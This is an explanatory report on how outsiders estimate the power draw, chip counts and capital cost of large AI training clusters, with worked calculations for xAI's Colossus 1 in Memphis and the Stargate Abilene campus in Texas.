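# Estimating the cost, power draw and facilities of a large AI training cluster

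## What a training cluster is and how an estimate is built up

A training cluster is a group of AI chips on one site, networked so that they can train a single model together. During training, a program sets the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, by processing huge amounts of text and other data. The largest sites hold hundreds of thousands of chips, cost tens of billions of dollars and need as much electricity as a city. The research institute Epoch AI tracks these sites, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) of capacity for computing equipment. By comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

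Owners disclose little about their clusters, so most available figures are outsiders' estimates. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on about 500 large systems for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, but owners had reported the power draw of only 15% of them.

Forecasters use such estimates to project future sites from past ones. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs and hardware cost of the leading systems roughly doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. If that trend continued, the leading system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of power and $200 billion of hardware. Governments want to know how their country's computing capacity compares with others', and some see control over computing as a way to regulate AI. Investors are among the intended readers of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), because a company can announce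 a gigawatt of capacity long before it builds it.

Grid planners have to prepare for data centers that disconnect suddenly. In Northern Virginia on July 22, 2026, numerous data centers switched to backup power after a fault on one transmission line, and roughly 3,000 MW of demand left the grid at once, according to *Large Load Risk* by Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) had already issued an alert in May, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), telling grid companies to address the risks from such loads. But Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Loads* that grid operators struggle to predict when a site will disconnect, because data center operators and their vendors often keep equipment specifications confidential.

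### From chip to campus

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. The main families are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. They differ from an ordinary central processor (CPU) in having circuits dedicated to those multiplications, support for short, low-precision number formats, and memory fast enough to keep those circuits supplied with data.

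A server is a computer that holds a few of these chips, commonly four or eight, along with CPUs, memory, internal networking and fans or pumps. Servers slot into a tall cabinet called a rack. Nvidia's NVL72 rack contains 72 GPUs wired together as one liquid-cooled system. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the rack is a little over two meters tall, takes up about half a square meter of floor and draws more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in a data center without AI commonly draws about 10. Rows of racks fill a building, and several buildings on one site make a campus.

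Lists of data centers use different definitions of a single data center. Epoch AI treats buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data center if they share an owner or operator, even if no network connects them. Pilz and colleagues require a contiguous campus. An entry can therefore be larger than any training cluster inside it, and the owner may divide the chips among several jobs or customers.

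Training puts so many chips in one place because they have to work in lockstep. Each chip runs its share of the data through the model, measures the error, and works backward to find how each of the model's internal numbers contributed to it. The chips then exchange results before the next step can start, so a slow connection anywhere leaves expensive hardware idle. The fastest connections within a rack use copper cables, which only work over short distances. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* concludes that a more powerful system therefore needs more GPUs in a smaller space. Working in lockstep also means that one failed machine can halt the whole run, and Meier and colleagues report that runs may stop and restart tens of times a day. Companies can spread a run over several sites, and may have to if no single location can supply enough power, but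 the long-distance links add more points of failure.

### The path of power and heat

Electricity usually reaches the campus over high-voltage transmission lines, though some sites have on-site generation from power plants at or beside the data center that supply it without using the public grid. A substation connects the site to the transmission lines. Its transformers lower the voltage to a medium level (11,000 to 15,000 volts in one Google design) for distribution around the buildings. Backup generators, typically diesel, connect to the same medium-voltage network and take over when the grid fails. Smaller transformers then lower the voltage to between 400 and 480 volts.

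The next item is the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries that carries the load for the seconds or minutes until the generators start. In the largest cloud data centers, the batteries last one or two minutes. Training sites often omit them for the computing equipment. A training program regularly saves its progress in a checkpoint, so a power cut destroys only the work done since the last one. Meier and colleagues report that the work the batteries would save doesn't justify their price. An estimator who budgets a UPS for every megawatt may therefore overestimate the cost of a training site.

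Overhead conductors called busways carry the current to the racks. There, power supply units turn alternating current into direct current at about 54 volts, and converters inside the servers lower the voltage further for the chips. Each conversion loses some electricity as heat. NVIDIA says the whole chain is less than 90% efficient in some cases, but it is promoting a replacement, distribution at 800 volts of direct current. *800 VDC Architecture*, a 2026 NVIDIA white paper by Huntington and Tu, still describes alternating current as the default and the 800-volt design as an addition to it.

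Nearly all the electricity that reaches the chips ends up as heat too, and in racks this dense, air can't remove it fast enough. Liquid coolant flows through metal blocks called cold plates, which are mounted on the chips. The warmed coolant leaves the rack and passes its heat to a separate loop of water, which flows out of the hall to a chiller, a refrigeration machine. An air-cooled chiller stands outdoors and uses fans to draw air over its hot coils. A water-cooled chiller passes the heat to another loop of water, which runs to a cooling tower. Some of the water evaporates there and carries the heat away. The design with a tower uses less electricity but more water. In both designs, the last piece of equipment has to stand outdoors, where a satellite can photograph it.

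### Peak power and average power

A megawatt figure means little until one knows which equipment it covers. The narrowest measure is thermal design power (TDP), the maximum sustained power, in watts, that a chip should draw according to its maker. Each wider measure multiplies the one before. Epoch AI has worked out the multipliers for Nvidia's GB200 generation, and a GPU with a round TDP of 1,000 watts shows their effect:

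| Measure | What it adds | Multiplier | Watts per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDP | the chip alone | | 1,000 |
| Server power | CPUs, memory, internal networking, fans or pumps | 1.53 | 1,530 |
| IT power | networking between servers, storage, other computers | 1.14 | 1,744 |
| Facility power | cooling, electrical losses, lighting | 1.4 | 2,442 |

So the chip itself accounts for about 41% of the power that the site must be able to supply.

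The last multiplier is based on power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is facility energy divided by IT energy over a period, usually a year. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that cooling and losses used nothing. Sizing a site requires the same ratio for maximum power capacity, or "peak PUE", which should be a little higher because cooling works hardest on hot days. Peak PUE is the least certain number in the table. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence for a particular site. The 1.4 is the average of two industry figures, 1.44 and 1.35, neither of which is a measured peak. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, estimates a year-round PUE of only about 1.145 for AI facilities in 2024. At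 a peak PUE of 1.2, the chip in the table would need 2,093 watts, about a seventh less than at 1.4.

Everything so far concerns peak capacity, which determines how many transformers and chillers the owner must buy. The electricity bill depends on average consumption. For a server, Smith and colleagues calculate it as:

average power = (operational power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

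Utilization here is the server's average computing rate over the year as a share of its maximum. They assume 80% utilization for training servers and an idle draw of 20% of rated power. Even if a server drew its full rating whenever it was working, its average draw would be 0.8 + (0.2 × 0.2), or 84% of the rating. Some industry experts told them that idle draw could be as high as 50%. That matters a good deal for servers that answer users' requests, which are often idle, but it raises the average for training servers only from 84% to 90%.

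According to Epoch AI, whole data centers typically average 60–80% of their capacity. A 100 MW facility that averages 70% uses about 613 gigawatt-hours a year, compared with 876 at full capacity. Some news reports cite interconnection capacity, the maximum power a site requests from its utility. This includes design margins, and Smith and colleagues estimate that average use is only around half of it, though they warn that the evidence is thin.

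### Three routes to an estimate

To estimate a training cluster's cost or power draw, outsiders can multiply up from the number of chips, work back from the cooling and power equipment they can see, or read what the owner has told regulators and the public.

The chip count gives the most reliable answer and is the hardest to get. The formula is the one behind the table:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

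The IT overhead factor of 1.14 covers networking and other computers, and multiplying the resulting IT power by peak PUE gives facility power. Pilz and colleagues compared estimates of this type with figures reported by owners and found a correlation of 0.97. This suggests the method is sound, though a correlation across systems of very different sizes can be high even when individual estimates are well off. The formula can also be used to estimate the number of chips from a known power capacity. At 1,744 watts each, 100 MW of IT power is enough for about 57,000 of the chips in the table. If the chip model is not public, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

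Working back from cooling starts with a sharp satellite image, at 30 cm per pixel or better, in which an analyst can identify the type of cooling unit and count its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The division accounts for the heat that the units also remove from power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's Omaha data center has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI used these figures to calculate a capacity of 210.5 MW, with a model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. A permit document gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

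Where Epoch AI had another reference value for a site, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. That range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the model was tuned on the reference data. Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another causes much larger errors. The formula for cooling towers once gave an impossible 1.5 GW for a Microsoft site that turned out to have air-cooled units. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside. Backup generators, which stand in rows beside the buildings, offer a cross-check because owners have often bought enough of them to cover peak demand, though this is becoming less common at the largest AI sites.

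Documents fill some of the gaps. Diesel generators pollute, so a data center normally needs an air quality permit, and the application lists the number and size of the generators and sometimes includes blueprints. Tax agreements, company reports and executives' posts on social media can add chip counts or megawatts. Documents are also the best evidence about buildings that don't exist yet. But plans change, many local governments put nothing online, and a company may give a figure in megawatts without specifying whether it means IT power or facility power.

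Agreement between methods is useful evidence only if the methods are independent. For instance, Epoch AI derives some of its chip ownership figures from its own data center estimates, so it leaves those figures out when it uses chip ownership to assess a data center. It believes that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site it estimates at 1,000 MW, that is a range of about 710 to 1,400 MW.

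### Counting computing instead of chips

A recent chip can do several times the work of an older one, so a count of chips says little about how much computing a site can do. The usual common unit is the H100-equivalent: an amount of computing equal to the peak 8-bit performance of one Nvidia H100, the dominant AI chip of 2024. ("8-bit" refers to one of the short number formats common in training.)

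H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Nvidia's data sheet lists double that last number because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that training runs mostly don't use. By this formula, 100,000 chips that can each perform 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second equal about 253,000 H100-equivalents.

Clusters can rank differently by power than by computing capacity. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's Trainium chips, leads on IT power with 1,037 MW, compared with 946 MW for Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, which relies mainly on Nvidia GPUs. But Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and New Carlisle at 818,000, so Colossus 2 has about 50% more computing capacity per megawatt. These capacity figures are peak ratings. When Pilz and colleagues estimate how large a system a training run needed, they assume that the run achieved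 40% of the peak.

Even a count of chips can be off by a factor of two. Nvidia's GB200 is a "superchip" that contains two GPUs, and a report of 50,000 GB200 chips usually means 50,000 GPUs, which is 25,000 superchips.

### The two parts of capital cost

Capital cost is the one-time cost of buying the hardware and building the site. In Epoch AI's model, computing hardware (servers and the network between them) makes up about two thirds of it, and the facility makes up the rest. Facility costs cover land, buildings, cooling, electrical equipment, utility works and installation labor.

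Published totals often cover only one part of a cluster's cost. Pilz and colleagues' $7 billion estimate for xAI's first Colossus cluster, as of March 2025, covers the hardware but not the building or power plant. The estimate is also rough, with a stated margin of error of a factor of about three in either direction. Large buyers negotiate chip prices in private, so the study applies the same 15% discount to every system.

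Costs per gigawatt are ambiguous in the same way as gigawatts, because they depend on which power is counted. Epoch AI put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power in 2025 and now uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Most of the difference comes from the change of unit, since dividing $44 billion by the IT overhead of 1.14 gives $38.6 billion.

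## Colossus 1: from 200,000 chips to megawatts and dollars

The chip-based formula is easiest to follow for a site whose owner has announced its chip count. Elon Musk has done that for Colossus 1, the cluster his company xAI (now SpaceXAI) built in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. When Pilz and colleagues published their study in April 2025, Colossus 1 was the leading system in their data, with 200,000 chips, a power requirement of about 300 MW and a hardware cost of $7 billion. They calculated the power and cost from Musk's chip count, using formulas simple enough to work through with a calculator.

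### The chip count

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* is a dated history of the site that draws on satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. Construction started in April 2024, and the cluster then grew in steps:

| Date | Chips | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2024 | about 25,000 H100s | 35 MW | $1.3 billion |
| September 2, 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 139 MW | $5.3 billion |
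| February 17, 2025 | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s | 278 MW | $10.5 billion |
| July 22, 2025 | the same, plus 30,000 B200s | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |

Epoch AI calculates the power and cost with a newer method than the one Pilz and colleagues used.

The H200 is an H100 with more memory. It has the same TDP of 700 watts and the same peak computing rate, so the 200,000 chips of February 2025 counted as 200,000 H100-equivalents. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's next generation. The 30,000 B200s make up 13% of the chips on the site, but 18% of its IT power and more than a quarter of its 276,000 H100-equivalents.

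Although xAI has said a lot about Colossus, the GPU count is still uncertain. On February 17, 2025, xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs, but Epoch AI notes in its supercomputer dataset that some evidence suggests the larger cluster was working by December 4, 2024, so an estimate of xAI's computing capacity at the end of 2024 could be off by a factor of two.

Chips can also be on site without running. In September 2025, satellite images showed that workers had removed some of the chillers and that a new substation didn't appear to be connected to the building yet. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of working capacity from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents, then restored it in November, when the substation was due to be supplying power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* includes a case study of Colossus, which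 found similar mismatches between company announcements and activity at the site.

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1's computing capacity, which it described as over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 MW. Earlier announcements add up to 230,000 GPUs, within about 5% of Anthropic's figure. Colossus 1 was no longer the largest site by the time of the deal. According to Epoch AI, New Carlisle passed it in June 2025 with about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

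### From chips to megawatts

Pilz and colleagues calculate peak power as:

facility power = chip TDP × number of chips × system overhead × PUE

If a site has two kinds of chip, they multiply each kind's TDP by its number and add the results before applying the overheads. At Colossus 1 both kinds had the same TDP in early 2025, so the calculation is short:

- 700 W × 200,000 chips = 140 MW
- 140 MW × 2.03 (system overhead) = 284 MW
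- 284 MW × 1.10 (PUE) = 313 MW

The published figure of 300 MW looks like a close match, but it is the same calculation after rounding. Pilz and colleagues write that the cluster needs as much power as 250,000 American households, and they get that number by dividing 312 MW by the 1.23 kW that a household draws on average. So the 300 MW can't serve as a check on the formula. (The comparison also sets the cluster's peak against the households' average, which makes the cluster look somewhat hungrier than it is.)

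The system overhead of 2.03 covers the CPUs, network switches, storage and everything else in the computer halls except the AI chips. Pilz and colleagues attribute it to Nvidia's specifications for the DGX H100, a server with eight H100 chips. But Nvidia rates that server at 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip, which is only 1.82 times the chip's own 700 W. The remaining factor of about 1.11 may come from switches and storage outside the server, which would add roughly that much, though Pilz and colleagues don't show this step.

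Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a later description of the same method, cites the same server specifications but changes the multiplier to 1.82. The formula then gives 280 MW for the 200,000 chips, which is the figure in Epoch AI's dataset. *Estimation* still describes the multiplier as covering network switches and storage, but 1.82 is just the server's rated power divided by that of its chips, so it includes nothing for equipment outside the server.

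Pilz and colleagues derived the PUE of 1.10 from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report on data centers, which put the average PUE of AI facilities at 1.14 in 2023, 0.29 below the average for all American data centers. They subtracted the same 0.29 from the overall average for each of the other years and got 1.12 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025. These are annual averages, while the rest of the formula uses peak power, so 1.10 is probably too low.

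### Rated, measured and average power

The formula gives 1,421 W per H100 before PUE. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) measured how much power an eight-H100 server at Brookhaven National Laboratory actually uses. They recorded its power once a minute while it was idle, while it trained several models, and during a stress test that kept its GPUs and CPUs as busy as possible. The most demanding training job taught a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model, to answer questions about pictures. It lasted eight hours and kept the GPUs 93% busy on average.

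Scaled up to 200,000 chips, their measurements compare with the ratings like this:

| Basis | Eight-chip server | Per chip | 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1.86 kW | 0.23 kW | 47 MW |
| Llama training, median | 7.92 kW | 0.99 kW | 198 MW |
| Llama training, peak | 8.42 kW | 1.05 kW | 211 MW |
| Stress test, peak | 8.48 kW | 1.06 kW | 212 MW |
| Nvidia's rating | 10.2 kW | 1.28 kW | 255 MW |
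| Formula with 2.03, before PUE | 11.4 kW | 1.42 kW | 284 MW |

The bottom row isn't quite comparable with the others, because it includes an allowance for networking and storage.

The training job's peak power was within 1% of the stress test's, so a light workload doesn't explain why the server stayed below its rating. The gap seems to come from the components other than the GPUs. If the eight GPUs drew their full 5.6 kW in the stress test, the other components drew about 2.9 kW, while the rating allows 4.6 kW for them. A rating has to allow for every component, including the fans, drawing its maximum power at once.

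These measurements come from one air-cooled server, and Latif and colleagues point out that memory, CPUs and fans differ between vendors. Colossus uses liquid-cooled Supermicro servers rather than DGX servers, with eight H100s per server and eight servers per rack, according to Supermicro's *Success Story xAI Colossus Cluster* (2024). At 64 chips per rack, the first 100,000 chips would need about 1,560 racks. Liquid cooling lets a server run its fans less, so the power draw per chip in Memphis could be lower than at Brookhaven. The measurements also leave out any effect of thousands of servers exchanging data over a network.

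Still, the people who size a site use the rating. Latif and colleagues explain that wasting some money on extra electrical equipment is better than having too little to run all the computers. At Brookhaven, for example, each rack can supply 70 kW and holds five H100 servers with a combined rating of 51 kW, which leaves a margin of 27%. Six servers at the measured peak would also draw 51 kW, so Latif and colleagues conclude that each rack could take one more server and keep its margin.

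Planners of ordinary data centers budget 25% to 50% less power than the equipment's rating, according to Uptime Institute, a data center standards and advisory organization. They do this because programs peak at different times and most software rarely pushes the hardware close to its rating. Neither reason applies well to a training cluster. Its chips work in lockstep on a single program, and the Llama job shows that training can keep a server near its practical maximum for hours. The chips could also stop together, and if 200,000 of them went from the training peak to idle at once, the site's demand would fall by about 160 MW.

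The electricity bill depends on the average power instead, and a rating is a poor estimate of it. People often calculate a training run's energy use by multiplying the hours of chip use by a rated power because, as *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) explains, real-time power measurements are rarely available months or years after the run. For the Llama job, using the TDP of the chips alone would underestimate the energy by 29%, since it ignores the rest of the server, and using the server's rating would overestimate it by 29%.

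A reasonable estimate for heavy training on H100s is about 1 kW per chip, or 80% of the server's rated power. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses this figure and notes that the heaviest jobs in another set of measurements averaged at most 76% of rated power. The Llama job's median was 78%.

Lighter workloads can draw far less than that. When Latif and colleagues trained an image classifier on 512 images at a time, the GPUs were 36% busy and the server drew 4.68 kW. With 4,096 images at a time, the server drew 6.26 kW, but training took about 5 hours instead of nearly 27 and used a quarter of the energy. A job that draws more power can therefore use less energy, so an estimator needs to know how long the job ran to convert between the two.

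### Checking the power estimate

Pilz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between calculated and reported power, which is good evidence that power scales with chip count and TDP as the formula assumes. But it is no evidence that the formula's multiplier should be 2.03, because multiplying every estimate by the same constant leaves the correlation unchanged. A multiplier of 1.82 or 5 would also have given 0.97.

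The reported figures also had to be adjusted. Some come from the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which lists average power during a benchmark test. Pilz and colleagues multiplied these by 1.5, the typical ratio of peak to average power among systems for which they had both, and then by PUE. Other owners may have reported either IT power or facility power, and it isn't always clear which.

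Epoch AI's dataset lists a reported power capacity of 150 MW for the first 100,000 chips in Colossus. With the 2024 PUE of 1.12, the estimate is 159 MW using an overhead of 2.03 and 143 MW using an overhead of 1.82. The reported capacity is about halfway between these estimates.

But the 150 MW is probably the supply that xAI arranged with the local utility, not a measurement. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, profiles the sites in *Colossus 1 & 2*. The profile cites a May 2025 utility document according to which xAI was receiving 150 MW from the grid at Colossus 1 and had asked for another 150 MW. The total of 300 MW is close to the formula's 280 or 313 MW and, unlike the published 300 MW, doesn't depend on the formula. It is still a loose check, because a grid request is a round number with some margin in it and xAI also had gas turbines on the site.

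Anthropic's figures of more than 300 MW and more than 220,000 GPUs provide another comparison. If the 300 MW is IT power, as Epoch AI presumes, that is about 1.36 kW per GPU, close to the 1.42 kW in the formula. If it is facility power, the IT power per GPU would be between 1 and 1.2 kW, depending on the PUE. Because both figures are minimums, the true ratio could be a little higher or lower in either case. These comparisons are too imprecise to settle whether 1.82 or 2.03 is the better multiplier for an H100 cluster, but an error of a factor of two looks very unlikely.

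### From chips to dollars

The cost formula has the same structure. It starts with a price per chip and multiplies up to a working cluster:

hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The factor of 1.64 converts the price of the chips into the price of complete servers. It is roughly the average of the factors for three older Nvidia chips, the P100 (1.54), V100 (1.69) and A100 (1.66), and doesn't include the H100. Each chip's factor comes from comparing the price of a single chip with the price of a whole Nvidia server around the time of its release.

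The factor of 1.23 adds the cost of the network between servers. Pilz and colleagues take networking to be 19% of the final hardware cost, which leaves 81% for the servers, and 1 ÷ 0.81 is 1.23.

The 0.85 is a 15% discount for buying in bulk, and it has the least support. Pilz and colleagues chose 15% partly because it brought their calculated costs closest to the costs owners had reported. But most of the reported costs are for public systems, and governments often get better prices than companies. Pilz and colleagues also cite Citi analysts, who implied that Microsoft paid 33% less than other buyers. If Microsoft and the buyers who paid full price bought equal numbers of chips, the average discount would be about 16%. For a buyer as large as xAI, 15% may well be too low.

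Together the three factors come to 1.71. For 200,000 chips, the result depends on the price as follows:

| Price per chip | Chips alone | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $4.0 billion | $6.9 billion |
| $25,000 | $5.0 billion | $8.6 billion |
| $30,000 | $6.0 billion | $10.3 billion |
| $40,000 | $8.0 billion | $13.7 billion |

Epoch AI's dataset lists a cost of $7.1 billion for the 200,000 chips. xAI didn't disclose this figure. When an owner hasn't reported a cost, the dataset relies on chip quantities and public prices. Dividing $7.1 billion by 1.71 and by the number of chips gives about $20,700 per chip. An often-quoted price for an H100 is around $30,000, which would bring the total to over $10 billion by the same calculation. The entry for the first 100,000 chips is $3.8 billion, which implies about $22,200 per chip. The method uses the latest known price from before a system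 opened, so a falling price could explain the difference between the two per-chip figures.

xAI may not have paid either price. Most suppliers don't publish wholesale prices, so Pilz and colleagues had to rely on retailers' listings and reports from experts, which vary by vendor and over time. The total also depends on what the quoted price includes. If $30,000 is the price of a complete server divided by eight, multiplying by 1.64 counts the rest of the server twice, and the total without that factor is $6.3 billion. If $30,000 is the price of a bare chip but xAI got the discount that Citi attributed to Microsoft, the total is $8.1 billion.

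Pilz and colleagues give a margin of error of about a factor of three either way at 90% confidence. For Colossus, that is a range of about $2.3 billion to $21 billion, which includes every result in the table. The margin also has to cover older systems and chips that were never for sale, such as Google's TPUs, so the error for a known number of H100s is probably smaller. The upper end would require a price of about $60,000 per chip.

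### What later estimates changed

Both formulas follow the method used in early 2025. Epoch AI now starts with the server power for each chip type, adds 14% for other IT equipment, and keeps IT power separate from facility power.

Pilz and colleagues named their use of a single multiplier as a key limitation. It makes little difference for H100s, since 2.03 gives 284 MW of IT power for the 200,000 chips and the newer method gives 278 MW. The gap is larger for the B200s that arrived in July 2025. The version xAI installed has a TDP of 1,200 W, so a multiplier of 2.03 would give 2.44 kW of IT power per chip. Epoch AI's separate overheads for that generation, 1.53 for the server and 1.14 for other IT equipment, give 2.09 kW. The old formula is therefore 17% too high, an error of only 10 MW for 30,000 chips but well over 100 MW for half a million.

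The overhead depends on the server as well as the chip. Nvidia also sells B200s in the DGX B200, an air-cooled server with eight chips, which Parshall lists at about 14.3 kW. Each chip has a TDP of 1,000 W, so the server overhead is 1.79, much closer to the H100's 1.82 than to the liquid-cooled version's 1.53. A fixed multiplier doesn't account for improvements in the equipment around the chips.

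The other change is in PUE. Epoch AI's older dataset gives 280 MW for the 200,000 chips and its newer history of the site gives 278 MW, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is facility power at a PUE of 1.10 and the second is IT power alone. With Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4 for companies other than the hyperscalers, 278 MW of IT power becomes 389 MW of facility power, about a quarter more than the 313 MW that Pilz and colleagues' formula gives. At the same PUE, today's 340 MW of IT power becomes 476 MW of facility power. Cleanview puts the site's current supply at roughly 500 MW, including the turbines. That would cover 476 MW, but it would also fit a lower PUE with more power in reserve.

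Epoch AI no longer uses chip prices to estimate cost. It multiplies IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for the facility. For 278 MW, this gives the $10.5 billion in the site's history. That figure doesn't confirm the $10.3 billion estimate based on a $30,000 chip, because the two totals cover different things. The newer one includes $3.3 billion for land, building, cooling and electrical equipment, which Pilz and colleagues left out. Its hardware share is only $7.2 billion, almost the same as the old estimate of $7.1 billion.

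The agreement on hardware is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI applies the same $26 billion to every kind of chip because the cost of AI chips per watt has hardly changed over time, so the figure does not reflect xAI's own purchases. The facility share has some outside support from an estimate by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, cited by Pilz and colleagues, of $11.7 million per megawatt, or $3.7 billion for 313 MW. But this too is an average, and xAI moved into an existing factory, so its spending on the building could be quite different.

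## Stargate Abilene: counting chips and pricing racks

The chip count for Colossus 1 was public, but estimators had to build up the cluster's cost from the price of a single chip. At Stargate Abilene, a campus in West Texas, Oracle fills the buildings with complete Nvidia racks. Analysts have published prices for a whole rack, so estimators don't need a multiplier to get from chip to server. However, press reports have disagreed by a factor of two about how many chips the racks hold.

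Several companies each pay for a different part of the site. The developer Crusoe built eight data center buildings on a campus run by Lancium, an energy company. Oracle leases the buildings and owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was trained at Abilene.

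Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a dated record of the site, estimates its IT power at 824 MW, its computing capacity at 1,019,000 H100-equivalents and its capital cost at $31.2 billion. The cost is 824 MW multiplied by Epoch AI's general rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, so it is not evidence of what Oracle and Crusoe paid.

### What counts as one GB200

Abilene uses the GB200 NVL72 rack. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis describes it as a stack of 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays. Each compute tray holds two boards, and each board has one Grace CPU and two Blackwell GPUs, so a rack has 18 × 2 × 2 = 72 GPUs and 18 × 2 = 36 CPUs. The switch trays connect the GPUs to each other.

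Each board is one GB200 superchip, so a rack contains 36 superchips. The 72 in "NVL72" is the number of GPUs. If a writer adds "NVL72" to "50,000 GB200s", the 50,000 could refer to GPUs, superchips or even racks.

This has caused confusion about Abilene. In its March announcement of the full campus, Crusoe (2025) wrote that each building could operate "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s", which taken literally means 50,000 racks. Fierce Network's *Crusoe starts phase 2 of 1.2 GW AI data center build* reported this as 50,000 superchips per building, which would be 100,000 GPUs. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* counted two GPUs per board, giving 400,000 GB200 boards or 800,000 Blackwell GPUs for the campus.

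### One building in megawatts

Power is the quickest way to tell which reading is right. A GPU in a GB200 has the same TDP as the B200s at Colossus 1, 1,200 W, and needs roughly 1.8 kW of server power. For one building:

- 1.8 kW × 1.14 (other IT equipment) = 2.05 kW of IT power per GPU
- 2.05 kW × 50,000 GPUs = 103 MW

The three readings of "50,000" then give very different campuses:

| What the 50,000 are | GPUs per building | IT power per building | Eight buildings |
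|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 50,000 | 103 MW | 0.82 GW |
| Superchips | 100,000 | 205 MW | 1.64 GW |
| Racks | 3.6 million | 7.4 GW | 59 GW |

Crusoe put the campus's total capacity at 1.2 GW, including cooling, so only the first row fits. The site would not have had enough power for the superchips counted in Techzine's *Oracle invests $40 billion in Nvidia GB200 superchips for OpenAI*, and the article itself raised that possibility.

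Rack power is the least certain input. At 1.8 kW per GPU, a rack draws 130 kW. SemiAnalysis put it at about 120 kW in its early description, while the venture capital firm Wing gives about 140 kW in *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*. The building comes out at 95 MW with 120 kW racks and 111 MW with 140 kW racks. Crusoe reported 103 MW of IT power per building, according to Epoch AI.

Oracle's September statement agrees with this. Magouyrk said that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, "representing 618 megawatts and 75% of total capacity". That is exactly 103 MW per building, and 618 MW is 75% of 824 MW. The match is not much of a check, though, because Oracle is Crusoe's tenant and both companies are probably quoting the same design figure.

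The number of chips Oracle delivered is a better test. In June 2026 Oracle had delivered 42% of Abilene's capacity, according to The Next Web. By September it had delivered 75%, and Magouyrk said the quarter's deliveries there came to 131,000 GPUs. If those GPUs are 33% of the campus, the whole campus has about 397,000. Dividing 824 MW by 397,000 gives 2.08 kW per GPU, within 2% of the formula.

Magouyrk also said the 131,000 GPUs were 1.9 times the previous quarter's deliveries, so that quarter's deliveries were about 69,000. If the first two buildings already held 100,000 GPUs before then, the running total was 169,000 at the end of May and 300,000 at the end of August. Those are 42% and 75% of 400,000, the same shares Oracle reported.

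Rounding in the 42% could put the campus total anywhere from 391,000 to 403,000, and Oracle may have included a few days of deliveries after the quarter ended. Neither would change the total by close to a factor of two. Oracle also can't have meant superchips when it said GPUs, because 800,000 GPUs sharing 824 MW would get about 1.03 kW each, less than the TDP of the bare chip.

### Six estimates of facility power

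Facility power is harder to estimate than IT power. In its methodology, Epoch AI reports six sources for the total power of an Abilene building. Some were direct reports of capacity, and others were calculated from the cooling equipment or the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value.

Anyone can repeat some of these calculations roughly with published figures:

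| Starting point | Calculation | Per building |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 103 MW × peak PUE of 1.4 | 144 MW |
| Crusoe's total for the campus | 1,200 MW ÷ 8 buildings | 150 MW |
| Substations | (200 MW + 1,000 MW) ÷ 8 buildings | 150 MW |
| First gas plant | 360 MW ÷ 2 buildings | 180 MW |

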